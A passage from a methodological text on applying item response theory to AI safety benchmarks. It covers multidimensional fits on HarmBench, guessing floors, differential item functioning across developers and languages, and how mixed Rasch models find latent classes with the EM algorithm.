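| 2PL, with seven harm categories separate | 7 | 0.255 |

A model whose three abilities follow HarmBench's item types predicts better than any exploratory model, and it has far fewer parameters than the exploratory model with three abilities (1,039 against 2,631). A model with seven abilities predicts very slightly better still. The exploratory models predict much better with two abilities than with one, but adding more abilities makes little difference. This is good evidence against a single 2PL scale, but almost no evidence of how many abilities there are.

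The top row of the table is suspicious. A Rasch model is a 2PL in which all discriminations are equal, so a well-fitted 2PL should match the visible responses at least as closely as the Rasch model does. This one did much worse, with a fit score in the audit of about 0.47 per visible response, compared with 0.31 for the Rasch model. The fitting procedure must have ended far from the best 2PL, either because of its starting assumptions or because the search stalled. So 0.470 is a poor guide to what one scale can achieve, and the drop from 0.470 to 0.258 greatly exaggerates the value of the extra abilities.

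A fair comparison also uses the same form of item curve throughout. For the Rasch model, going from one ability to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. The three-ability Rasch model has a better BIC than both the one-ability Rasch model and the three-ability 2PL. Comparing only the one-ability Rasch model with the three-ability 2PL would seem to support a single scale, because the one-ability model has the better BIC of the two.

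The choice of which data to hide also matters. Stewart and colleagues hid single responses, so the model was fitted to most of each system's responses, and perhaps to a near-copy's response to the same item. In their item-level analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hid whole systems, which tests whether the item parameters carry over to new systems. Hiding whole families would be stricter still, because otherwise the data can include systems related to the hidden one.

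### A floor under the pass probability

The 3PL, or three-parameter logistic model, adds a floor to each item's curve:

P(pass) = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Test designers added the 3PL's floor, the lowest probability of passing an item, for multiple-choice questions, which people can answer correctly by guessing. On a question with four options, the floor should be about 0.25. HarmBench doesn't involve guessing, but a system with a weak tendency to refuse can still pass an item for other reasons. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the 2PL and 3PL on all eight of their benchmarks using AIC, a score like BIC with a smaller penalty for extra parameters. AIC favoured the 3PL only on HarmBench. They suggest that the floor there comes from a lenient judge that passes some unsafe responses.

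A floor on the chance of passing greatly reduces the log-loss from unexpected passes. Suppose a system's ability is three units below an item's difficulty and the discrimination is 1. The 2PL gives it a 0.05 chance of passing, so a pass adds 3.05 to the total log-loss. With a floor of 0.30, the chance rises to 0.33 and the same pass adds only 1.10. If a system with poor refusal ability passes a block of items for a reason specific to that system, a 2PL with one ability predicts those results badly. A 3PL can partly compensate by raising the floor on those items, but it still cannot predict which systems will pass them.

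Copyright items are a plausible case. They are requests for protected text such as song lyrics, and Stewart and colleagues argue that the result depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A system that would comply with almost any request still passes if it has not memorised the words. Once copyright has its own ability, including a floor no longer improves the fit. Adding one to the three-ability model slightly worsens the log-loss, from 0.258 to 0.261.

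The gain from three abilities is 0.064 when measured from the one-ability 3PL, instead of 0.212 from the 2PL. The 3PL's floor explains part of the difference, but most of it is due to the 2PL's bad fit, which the 3PL avoided. We can tell because even the Rasch model came within 0.008 of the 3PL. The smaller gain is still reliable, because it appeared in all five splits, and in every split the worst of the 20 three-ability fits beat the best of the 20 one-ability fits.

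Ignoring a real guessing floor can also create structure that isn't there. Paquin and Jain measured how much each model's accuracy on science and mathematics questions in MMLU fell as the questions required deeper reasoning. Accuracy seemed to fall more for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.772 between ability and the slope. They then simulated data with a guessing floor of 0.25 and no such effect, and the correlation was −0.899, because weak models were already near the floor and their accuracy couldn't fall much further. When Paquin and Jain built the floor into the response model, accuracy still fell more for stronger models, but the difference was modest.

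### How large the improvement is

On MMLU, by contrast, a second ability is easy to detect but makes almost no difference. Paquin and Jain gave each of 1,000 leaderboard entries one ability for the 3,153 science, technology and mathematics items and another for the remaining 10,889. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. On the 5% of responses that had been hidden, the two-ability model's log-probability was 243.6 nats (natural-log units) higher than the one-ability model's. This improvement was 8.2 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

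The figure of 243.6 is a total over 703,696 hidden responses, while HarmBench's 0.064 is an average per response, so the two can't be compared directly. Both use natural logarithms, as the fit scores in the HarmBench audit confirm, so dividing 243.6 by 703,696 gives about 0.00035 nats per response. The HarmBench gain totals about 410 nats over some 6,450 hidden responses. The two totals are of similar size, but the HarmBench gain per response is more than 180 times as large.

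The item-level results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are also totals, over 134 × 5,055 = 677,370 responses. Adding a second ability gained 14,718 nats, a third 6,794 and a fourth 2,286.

| Test | Comparison | Gain per held-out response, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, all items | one ability (3PL) to three | 0.064 |
| HarmBench without copyright | one ability (2PL) to two | 0.015 |
| Eight safety benchmarks | one ability to two | 0.022 |
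| Eight safety benchmarks | two abilities to three | 0.010 |
| Eight safety benchmarks | three abilities to four | 0.003 |
| MMLU | one ability to two | 0.00035 |

A gain of 0.064 raises the typical probability that the model gives to the actual result from about 0.72 to 0.77. The gain on MMLU would raise a typical probability from 0.7000 to 0.7002. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies hid responses in different ways and some tests are noisier than others. But these differences could hardly explain a 180-fold difference in the gains.

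With 14 million responses, a significance test can detect departures from one scale that make no practical difference to most systems. An evaluator should report the gain per response and check which systems it comes from. Paquin and Jain found that 83.5% of the models had two standardised abilities within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. A few models' abilities differed substantially, including those of Qwen2-72B, whose science and mathematics ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its other ability. These few models barely affect an average over a thousand, but somebody choosing one of them for mathematical work would want to know about the difference.

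### What the extra dimensions contain

On HarmBench, the second dimension mostly reflects the copyright items. Ability on direct requests correlates at 0.785 with ability on contextual requests, while ability on copyright requests correlates at only 0.451 with the former and 0.603 with the latter. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison, separating direct from contextual requests still improved prediction in all five new splits, but only from 0.293 to 0.278 (lower is better).

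The running example is therefore much more extreme than the real test. In the example, systems that do well on direct requests do badly on contextual ones, but on HarmBench they usually do well on both. Scoring the two kinds of request separately still adds some information on HarmBench, though Stewart and colleagues say that the remaining gain doesn't establish two distinct tendencies.

The eight-benchmark study does contain a reversal. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single ability to all the items, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had strong positive loadings (+0.92 and +0.90), while OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for excessive refusal, had a loading of −0.64. Over-refusal lies on the same axis as refusal but points the other way, so it did not need a second ability. Averaging the three pass rates therefore combines scores that partly cancel. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the researchers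 reproduced the ranking by this average with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing only the direction of OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation to 0.96. However, the reversed average measures strictness, not safety in general.

Some safety tests depend mainly on reasoning. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, fitted a multidimensional model to results from 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to test reasoning and ten to test safety. The analysis did not use these labels. It found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety, and found the same two when repeated from scratch. The next table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. It omits plus and minus signs because the direction of an estimated axis is arbitrary.

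| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | safety | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book a ride, and a model has to keep track of who did what before stereotypes can affect its answer. A low score may therefore show confusion more than bias. WMDP asks for knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon, and a wrong answer counts as safe. The sign of the relationship with reasoning matters here, since stronger reasoning goes with lower scores and a weak model can look safe because it knows little. HarmBench's direct and contextual items both aligned with safety, and its copyright items did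 so much less, which agrees with the HarmBench audit.

Ai2 also reports that the model correctly predicted 79% of held-out results, compared with 70% for a rule that expects a system to do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. That comparison is weak evidence about the number of dimensions, because the simple rule ignores the difficulty of individual questions and a model with one ability would probably beat it too. The pattern of correlations is stronger evidence, but it depends on the choice of benchmarks. A collection of six reasoning tests and ten safety tests is well suited to producing a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, and Ai2 acknowledges that another collection could produce others. All the AI systems in the study date from March 2025 or earlier.

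### Why agreement with the pass rate proves little

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* fitted a one-ability 2PL model to each of six safety benchmarks and compared the estimated abilities with ordinary pass rates. The rank correlation was between 0.97 and 1.00 on every benchmark. The paper cites this agreement and a check on the items as a sign that the model's assumptions are reasonable.

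The correlation between estimated ability and number of passes would be high whether or not one ability scale fit the results, because both numbers come from the same responses. Under the Rasch model, ability depends only on the number of passes, so when all systems answer the same items, the rank correlation is exactly 1 for any set of results. The 2PL model replaces the plain total with a weighted one, and the paper's version requires every weight to be positive, so the two totals will nearly always rank systems in much the same order.

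Matching the ranking by pass rate is little evidence that a single scale fits. In the running example, with HarmBench's mix of direct and contextual items, a single Rasch scale ranks the systems exactly as their pass rates do but badly mispredicts how each class does on each kind of item.

The paper's check on the items can also miss a poor fit to a single scale. It averages the predicted pass probabilities over all systems and compares the result with each item's actual pass rate. The typical error was at most 0.04. In the balanced version of the running example, the error would be zero, because the scale predicts a 50% pass rate for every item and 50% of systems pass each one. The paper describes this as a check on data used to fit the model, and notes that safety may not be a single trait. The close agreement with pass rates is useful for the paper's main purpose, reproducing a leaderboard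 with fewer items. Showing that one scale is adequate would require residual correlations or a comparison with a larger model on held-out responses.

### Several traits or several classes

The HarmBench audit, the eight-benchmark study, BenchMIRT and the MMLU audit all test whether systems differ on more than one trait, but none fitted a model with latent classes. Their models give every system a position on each of several continuous scales and do not test whether systems form separate groups on those scales. Latent classes can produce the same correlations between items as an extra trait, so the evidence against a single scale on HarmBench is not evidence for hidden classes there. The near-perfect correlation on MMLU also does not rule out a small class of unusual models.

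## Comparing known groups of systems item by item

An evaluator who suspects hidden classes usually already knows which company developed each system, whether its weights are public, what language the prompts were in, and whether the system reasoned at length before answering. Groups defined by any of these facts might differ in which items are hard for them. Checking for such differences takes a short calculation for each item, and it makes sense to do this before searching for unrecorded groups.

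Searching for latent classes is harder than comparing known groups because membership is unknown. Cho, Suh and Lee (2016) explain in *An NCME Instructional Module on Latent DIF Analysis* that the evaluator has to choose the number of classes and assign each respondent to one before comparing any items. Mistakes at either step carry over into the comparison. In the simulations for *Differential Item Functioning Detection With Latent Classes* (2011), mixture models recovered class membership poorly under every condition. Grouping systems by developer avoids these errors because each system's developer is already known. If a latent class turned out to consist of one developer's systems, comparing developers directly could have found the same difference.

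Another advantage of prompt language and reasoning mode is that the evaluator can change them. If the evaluator tests 30 models with reasoning switched on and again with it off, differences in training cannot explain the result, because each model is compared with itself. The two rows for a model aren't independent, so the analysis has to keep them paired. The evaluator cannot change a model's developer, so a difference between developers could come from training data, model size, release date or any other difference between their systems.

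### When a gap between groups is DIF

An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, if systems from different groups have different chances of passing it at the same ability. An item has no DIF if, for every group and at every ability,

P(pass, given ability and group) = P(pass, given ability)

When this fails for two groups, A and B, Wallin and Huang express the gap in log-odds:

log-odds of a pass in B − log-odds of a pass in A = shift + slope difference × ability

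If the slope difference is zero, the DIF is uniform, and the item is easier for one group by the same amount at every ability. A shift of +0.8, for example, multiplies group B's odds of a pass by about 2.2. If the slope difference isn't zero, the DIF is non-uniform, and the item can be easier for one group at low ability and for the other at high ability.

A gap in pass rates between two groups may only reflect a difference in ability, which psychometricians call impact, rather than differential item functioning (DIF). Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, therefore stress "the need to compare the comparable". The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning*, by Derek Briggs and Claude Code, gives an example in which 745 male and 755 female students answer 31 questions on a school mathematics test. On question 26, 36.2% of the males and 30.3% of the females were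 right, but among students with similar total scores the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On question 12, the females led by only three percentage points, but among students matched on total score, their odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times the males', a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

An item can show DIF and still be fair, because it may depend on a second trait that the test is supposed to cover. The problem is then the use of a single scale, not the item.

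### The Mantel-Haenszel test, step by step

*Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) describes how to use the Mantel-Haenszel procedure on test items. The procedure requires only counts. The evaluator sorts systems into bands of similar ability, compares the groups within each band, and combines the comparisons. In this invented example, developers X and Y each have 20 systems, and the table shows how many of them passed one item.

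| Ability band | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 4 | 5 of 12 |
| Middle | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| High | 8 of 12 | 3 of 4 |
| All systems | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Y's systems do better than X's in every band. The overall pass rates are equal only because more of X's systems are in the high band.

To combine the bands, we multiply X's passes by Y's failures in each band, divide by the number of systems in the band, and add the results, which gives (1 × 7)/16 + (1 × 2)/8 + (8 × 1)/16 = 1.19. The same calculation with X's failures and Y's passes gives (3 × 5)/16 + (3 × 2)/8 + (4 × 3)/16 = 2.44. Dividing 1.19 by 2.44 gives the common odds ratio, 0.49. At similar ability, the odds that one of X's systems passes are about half the odds for one of Y's.

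The significance test compares X's actual passes with the number expected if the developers' systems behaved alike within each band. X has a quarter of the systems in the low band, so it would be expected to have a quarter of the six passes there, or 1.5. The other bands add 1.5 and 8.25, for an expected total of 11.25 against an actual 10. The test subtracts a correction of 0.5 from the gap of 1.25, squares the result, and divides it by the variance that chance would produce, which is 1.97 here. The resulting statistic is 0.29, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

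Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, treats an odds ratio above about 1.9 in either direction as large DIF and one below about 1.5 as negligible. The odds ratio here is 2.05 in Y's favour, which is large DIF by that standard, but 40 systems give almost no evidence of it. With the same proportions, it would take a little over 200 systems for this item to reach significance. An evaluator with a few dozen systems should therefore report the size and uncertainty of each difference, and shouldn't conclude that an unflagged item is free of DIF.

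The number of bands is a compromise. Briggs and Claude Code use ten for 1,500 students. With 30 systems, ten bands would leave many that contain only one developer's systems, and those bands contribute nothing to the comparison. But wider bands match systems less closely, so one developer's systems may still be safer than the other's within a band.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression avoids bands by using ability as a continuous number. For each item, the evaluator fits three models of the log-odds of a pass:

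1. constant + b1 × ability
2. constant + b1 × ability + b2 × group
3. constant + b1 × ability + b2 × group + b3 × ability × group

Group is 0 for one developer's systems and 1 for the other's. If adding b2 clearly improves the fit, the item has uniform DIF, and b2 estimates the shift. If adding b3 improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. On question 20 of the school test, adding b2 improved the fit by 18.5, well above the significance threshold of 3.84, while adding b3 improved it by only 0.002. The males had about the same advantage on that question at every score.

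The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. Suppose an item has difficulty 0 for both groups but discrimination 1.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. The pass probabilities are then 0.82 and 0.65 at an ability of +1, and 0.18 and 0.35 at −1, so the differences cancel over a balanced range of abilities.

When the regression is fitted to few systems, the estimate of b2 may grow without limit, for example if all 11 of a developer's systems pass an item. Stewart and colleagues therefore used a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.

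Regression can also include several labels at once, which helps when labels overlap. If most of one developer's systems use reasoning, a difference between reasoning modes could look like a difference between developers. Including both labels can separate the two effects, provided the labels don't overlap completely. For longer lists of labels, Wallin and Huang describe Rasch trees, which repeatedly split the respondents by whichever recorded characteristic most changes the item difficulties. Because these groups are found by searching the data, any significance test has to account for that search.

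### Why the comparison needs anchor items

Both tests match systems on ability, but they estimate ability from the same items that the evaluator wants to test. An anchor item, which the evaluator assumes is equally hard for both groups, fixes the scale for comparing them. Wallin and Huang show the effect of a wrong anchor using five Rasch items. The first three are equally hard for both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for group B, by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds.

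| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in B's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True differences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

Taking item 5 as the anchor forces its difference to zero. To compensate, the estimates of every group B system's ability and every item's difficulty for that group rise by 0.8. Item 5, which has the most DIF, now seems to have none, and the three sound items seem to have DIF against group B.

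We cannot detect the mistake from the data, however many systems we test, because the shift in ability cancels the shift in difficulties, as in the running example. On item 4, group B's advantage is +0.6 under the true description and −0.2 + 0.8 = +0.6 under the wrong one. If the two groups really have the same average ability, the wrong anchor would still make group B look safer in general but unusually weak on three items.

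If no item is known to be a good anchor, the evaluator needs an assumption about the whole set of items. One option is to assume that most items are free of DIF and choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences. Under the Rasch model, this sets the median difference to zero, which recovers the true differences here because three of the five are 0. If the true differences were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6 and the rule would choose the wrong scale.

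The problem is worse in the running example of direct and contextual requests, where class 2 differs from class 1 by −4 on half the items and +4 on the other half. Any scale that puts zero between those values gives the same sum, so the rule doesn't determine which scale to use.

A common compromise is purification, in which the evaluator tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, recalculates ability and tests again until the list of flagged items stops changing. The remaining items may still be biased, because each round depends on the scale from the round before. If every item is harder for one group than it should be, no score calculated from those items can separate the bias from a real difference in ability.

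Some comparisons need no anchor. The difference between items 5 and 1 is 0.8 in both rows of the table, so an evaluator can report that item 5 is easier relative to item 1 for group B than for group A, without knowing which item accounts for the difference.

Matching systems on the plain total score is enough under the Rasch model but not under the 2PL. If the 2PL holds and one developer's systems are safer overall, matching on the plain total can make items appear to have DIF when they have none. For safety tests, it is usually better to match on an ability estimate that takes item discriminations into account.

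### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied both tests to HarmBench. They compared only developers with at least eight models in the table, which were OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11. For the Mantel-Haenszel test, they sorted models into three bands by fitted ability. They did not estimate separate item parameters for each developer or select anchors, because nobody has established that such methods work with groups this small. In effect, all the items in each score served as the anchor.

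With 398 items, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 20 false flags. To avoid this, they simulated 5,000 tables from the fitted model with no differential item functioning (DIF), keeping each model's developer label, and recorded the largest test statistic in each table. They flagged an item in the real table only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maximums. If there were no DIF and the simulation were realistic, the chance of flagging any item would be 5%.

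| Score used to match models | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright items | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven harm categories | 2 | 5 |

When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, they flagged at least 13 items that the two groups had different chances of passing. When they matched the models on ability within each type of request, nearly all the flags disappeared. The main exception in the last row is cybercrime, where the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged two items and logistic regression flagged four.

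The simulated tables treat models of equal ability as independent, so a few closely related models that fail an item for the same reason can push that item past the cutoff. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this clustering may have inflated the number of flags on the overall score.

The flags disappeared, as we would expect if HarmBench mixes several traits, which its poor fit to a single scale already suggested. If developer X's systems have ability +1 on direct requests and −1 on contextual ones, and developer Y's have the reverse, their overall abilities on a balanced test are equal. An evaluator who matches on the overall score will find that every contextual item favours Y by about 2 in log-odds. Matching on contextual ability removes the difference, because it compares only systems equally good at contextual requests.

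X and Y still differ in this example, but the finer matching moves the difference from the items to the developers' average contextual abilities. Stewart and colleagues likewise note that their narrower scores come from the items under test and can absorb a developer difference specific to that type of request. The missing flags are therefore evidence against a single score, but not evidence that the two developers' models behave alike. Reporting each developer's average on each narrower score alongside the flags would show which scores absorbed the difference.

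Matching systems on their scores within narrower categories can hide more differential item functioning (DIF), because each item makes up more of the score used to test it. HarmBench's "general harm" category has only 22 items, so each one noticeably affects the score. In a category with one item, systems with the same score would also have the same result on that item, so it could never show DIF.

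Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models with open-weight ones. The closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and the open ones 50.7%. Despite this large difference, neither test flagged any item for DIF under any of the scores. This is only limited evidence that no DIF exists. If most closed models have high ability and most open ones low ability, few bands will contain enough of both for a good comparison. The open-weight group also includes models from many developers, whose particular weaknesses may cancel out.

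### The same items in another language

Translated tests allow an unusually clean comparison because the same models take each version. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 open-weight models the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge items from Global MMLU in seven.

A language model may well be weaker in Swahili than in English, which would make every Swahili item look harder. To separate this from DIF, Dhar and colleagues fitted a Rasch model in each language and used anchors to line up the scales. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. On MGSM that gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test.

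| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Languages compared with English | 10 | 6 |
| Tested items with DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34.2–63.1% | 21.0–69.1% |
| Average size of the difficulty shift, in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The effects are large. For flagged items on both tests, the change in difficulty shifted the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points. The percentages of flagged items exclude the anchors, which the researchers picked for their stability. On MGSM, the 48.3% of tested items that were flagged amounts to about 90 problems, or 36% of the full set. Choosing anchors from the same data being tested also carries the risk shown in the five-item example, since an item can keep a steady rank without being equally hard in every language.

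Swahili accounts for much of the MMLU average. DIF appeared in 69.1% of the items tested in Swahili, while the other five languages average about 24%. The results by subject are harder to explain. Dhar and colleagues found that science and medicine items kept their order of difficulty across languages better than other items, and concluded that science items are more stable. But science, technology and mathematics items had the highest rate of DIF, 45.1%, against 23.5% in the humanities. Agreement in ranking is a different measure from the number of significant shifts, and an evaluator who wants to reuse particular items needs the results for those items.

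None of these items tests safety, and all the models have fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to a translated refusal test on larger systems. Such a test would also need a judge that is equally strict in every language, which is mostly not a concern with mathematics items.

### When the recorded groups are the wrong ones

Two recorded groups can differ on an item even when a different, unrecorded grouping accounts for the difference. Cohen and Bolt (2005), in *A Mixture Model Analysis of Differential Item Functioning*, tested for DIF between men and women and then fitted a mixture model to find the classes for whom the items worked differently. They concluded that the recorded characteristic often has "a very weak relationship" with those classes. Samuelsen (2005), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning From a Latent Class Perspective*, gives figures from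 a 2002 version of their work. The model assigned over half of the women to the class associated with men, and nearly 40% of the men to the class associated with women, so knowing somebody's gender revealed little about their class.

When known groups match the latent classes only weakly, comparing the groups hides the size of the difference between the classes. In the running example, the odds of passing a direct request are about 55 times higher in class 1 than in class 2. Suppose an evaluator who doesn't know the classes compares two developers. Most of developer X's systems belong to class 1, and the same share of developer Y's belong to class 2. Every system has the same overall ability, so matching systems on ability doesn't change the comparison.

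| Share of each developer's systems in its main class | Odds ratio between developers on a direct item |
|---|---|
| 100% | 55 |
| 90% | 17 |
| 80% | 7.2 |
| 70% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1 |

At 60%, a very large difference between classes falls just short of the threshold for large DIF. At 50%, comparing developers reveals no DIF on any item, however many systems the evaluator tests. Samuelsen simulated 20-item tests with 500 or 2,000 people and likewise found that as the match between recorded groups and classes weakened, the Mantel-Haenszel test detected fewer of the items with DIF and underestimated the size of the DIF.

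Developer names could easily be a weak match for the latent classes, because a company may change its safety training from one generation of models to the next, and two companies may train on similar data. Where the records don't include the training method, the developer's name is only a stand-in for it. Cohen and Bolt's alternative is to look for the classes first, using only the responses, and then check which recorded characteristics the members of each class share.

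## How the mixed Rasch model finds unknown classes

An evaluator who looks for classes before comparing developers or languages has only the table of passes and failures to work from. The evaluator needs to know the classes to estimate how hard each item is for them, but needs those difficulties to assign systems to classes. Rost solved this problem in 1990 by removing ability from the calculation, then alternating between assigning systems to classes and estimating the item difficulties for each class.

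### A Rasch scale in each class

Within a class, the mixed Rasch model is the ordinary Rasch model with that class's own difficulties:

P(pass, given class) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty in that class)))

The difficulties in each class sum to zero. Each class also has a size, which is the share of systems that belong to it, and every system belongs to exactly one class. Since we don't know which one, the probability of a system's row of results is an average over the classes:

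P(row) = size 1 × P(row, given class 1) + size 2 × P(row, given class 2) + …

The average has to cover whole rows, because averaging item by item would lose the combinations of passes that distinguish the classes.

With one class, the mixed Rasch model is the ordinary Rasch model. If all the systems in each class have the same ability, it becomes the simple latent class model, in which each item has a fixed pass probability within a class. These probabilities can take any values, because each class has as many free parameters as items. On a ten-item test, the ten parameters are the shared ability and nine difficulties, with the tenth difficulty set so that all ten sum to zero.

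### Removing ability

The probability of a row within a class still depends on the system's ability, which is unknown and different for every system. Estimating all the abilities along with the difficulties looks like the obvious solution, but Frick, Strobl and colleagues (2011), in *Flexible Rasch Mixture Models with Package psychomix*, note that this method is inconsistent, meaning that its errors don't vanish as the number of systems grows. Rost instead used the fact that the total score S is sufficient for ability, and split the probability in two:

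P(row, given class) = P(S, given class) × P(row, given S and class)

The first factor concerns how many items a system passes, and the second concerns which ones. Only the first depends on ability.

Suppose a class 1 system in the running example answers one direct item (difficulty −2) and one contextual item (difficulty +2), and passes exactly one of them. The two ways this can happen have the probabilities

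P(only the direct item) = exp(ability + 2) / C

P(only the contextual item) = exp(ability − 2) / C

where C is the same in both. If we divide the first by the sum of the two, C and ability both cancel:

P(direct, given one pass) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(−2)) = 0.982

| Ability of a class 1 system | Passes only the direct item | Passes only the contextual item | Chance that a single pass is on the direct item |
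|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.267 | 0.005 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.982 |
| +3 | 0.267 | 0.005 | 0.982 |

A system's ability changes how often it passes exactly one item, but not which item that is likely to be. In class 2, where the difficulties are reversed, the chance is 0.018 at every ability.

For a longer test, let D be the sum of the difficulties of the items that a system passed, using the difficulties for the class in question. Then

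P(row, given S and class) = exp(−D) / (sum of exp(−D) over every possible row with S passes)

Rost's model has a separate parameter for the probability of each total score in each class, so it makes no assumption about how ability is distributed within a class. On a ten-item test with two classes, that gives 37 free parameters: one for the class sizes, 18 for the item difficulties and 18 for the total scores.

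This freedom requires many parameters on a long test. With HarmBench's 398 usable items, two classes would need 1,589 parameters, half of them to describe the distribution of total scores, and the table has only 81 systems. Frick and colleagues describe a simpler version, proposed by Rost and von Davier in 1995, in which two numbers per class control the location and spread of the total scores. That reduces the count to about 800 but requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The choice between the two versions doesn't affect the estimated difficulties when there is one class, but Frick and colleagues point out that it does when there are two or more, because total scores then help determine which systems belong to which class.

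### The probability that a system belongs to a class

Once we have difficulties, class sizes and total-score probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system belongs to class 1:

P(class 1, given row) = size 1 × P(row, given class 1) / P(row)

Suppose the two classes are equally large and have the same distribution of total scores. A system that passes only the direct item then has a 0.982 chance of belonging to class 1. If only 10% of systems belonged to class 1, that chance would be 0.86.

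Evidence accumulates quickly over a longer test. On a balanced test in the running example, with equal classes, the odds that a system belongs to class 1 are

exp(4 × (direct passes − contextual passes))

A system that passes 44 direct items and 6 contextual ones almost certainly belongs to class 1. Real classes are unlikely to differ so much. If the difficulties were −0.25 and +0.25 instead of −2 and +2, the 4 in the formula would become 0.5. A system with 27 direct passes and 23 contextual ones would then have a 0.88 chance of belonging to class 1, and a system with 25 of each would have a 0.50 chance.

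Programs usually also assign each system to its most probable class, which hides how close the decision was. In an example from Cho and colleagues, one respondent is assigned to class 2 with a membership probability of 0.523, and another to class 1 with a membership probability of 0.992. They measure the uncertainty as 1 minus the largest class probability, which is 0.477 for the first respondent and 0.008 for the second. An evaluator who publishes class labels should also publish these uncertainties.

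### Sorting and estimating in turn

Rost estimated the model with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current difficulties and class sizes to calculate the probability that each system belongs to each class. The M-step uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the difficulties, class sizes and total-score probabilities.

An invented example shows how the algorithm can find the classes with no initial information about them. Suppose 1,000 systems each pass exactly two items on a test with two direct items and two contextual ones. If they come in equal numbers from the two classes of the running example, about 466 pass both direct items, 466 pass both contextual items, and 68 pass one of each. The algorithm starts with a poor guess that gives direct items a difficulty of −0.1 and contextual items +0.1 in class 1, and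 the reverse in class 2.

In the first E-step, a system has a 0.60 chance of belonging to class 1 if it passed both direct items, 0.40 if it passed both contextual items, and 0.50 if it passed one of each. The M-step therefore counts 0.60 of each of the 466 systems in the first group toward class 1, for a total of 279. The second group adds 187 and the third adds 34. In this weighted group of 500, 59% pass each direct item and 41% pass each contextual item. The difficulties that reproduce those percentages are −0.28 for the direct items and +0.28 for the contextual items, which are already further apart than the starting guess.

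| Round | Chance of class 1 after passing both direct items | New difficulty of direct items in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.50 |
| 4 | 0.998 | −1.97 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | −2.00 |

The algorithm recovers the true difficulty of −2 in five rounds. It needs the classes to start with different difficulties, because otherwise every class probability would have stayed at 0.50. Programs usually start from random values for this reason, and which class is numbered 1 depends on those values. If direct items in class 1 had started at +0.1, the algorithm would have found the same two classes with their numbers swapped.

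Each round improves the fit to the table or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. The usual precaution is to run it from many random starts and keep the best result. *A Relation between a Between-item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch*, by Rijmen and De Boeck, fitted two classes to 800 simulated tables, each with 1,000 people and 20 items, from ten starts per table. The starts gave noticeably different results for only ten tables. Safety tables have far fewer rows and far more columns, so this is not much reassurance. In the HarmBench audit, the one-ability 2PL fitted worse than the simpler Rasch model even with the best of 20 starts. An evaluator should report how many starts reached the best solution.

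### Why the algorithm uses fractions of systems

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes every respondent as part of all the classes, with different weights. Mislevy and Verhelst (1987), in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, give an example in which moving each system entirely into its most probable class at every round would fail badly.

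A mixture model can estimate the size of a class well even when it cannot identify most of its members. In one constructed data set, 1,000 people answered four items according to a Rasch model and 200 guessed at random. A model with a Rasch class and a guessing class estimated that 16.4% of people were guessers, close to the true 16.7%. But only people who failed all four items were more likely than not to be guessers, with a probability of 0.53. Among those who passed exactly one item, the probability ranged from 0.13 to 0.48, depending on the item. If the algorithm had assigned only the people with four failures to the guessing class, it would have estimated that guessers never pass an item, although they passed each item at least 15% of the time.

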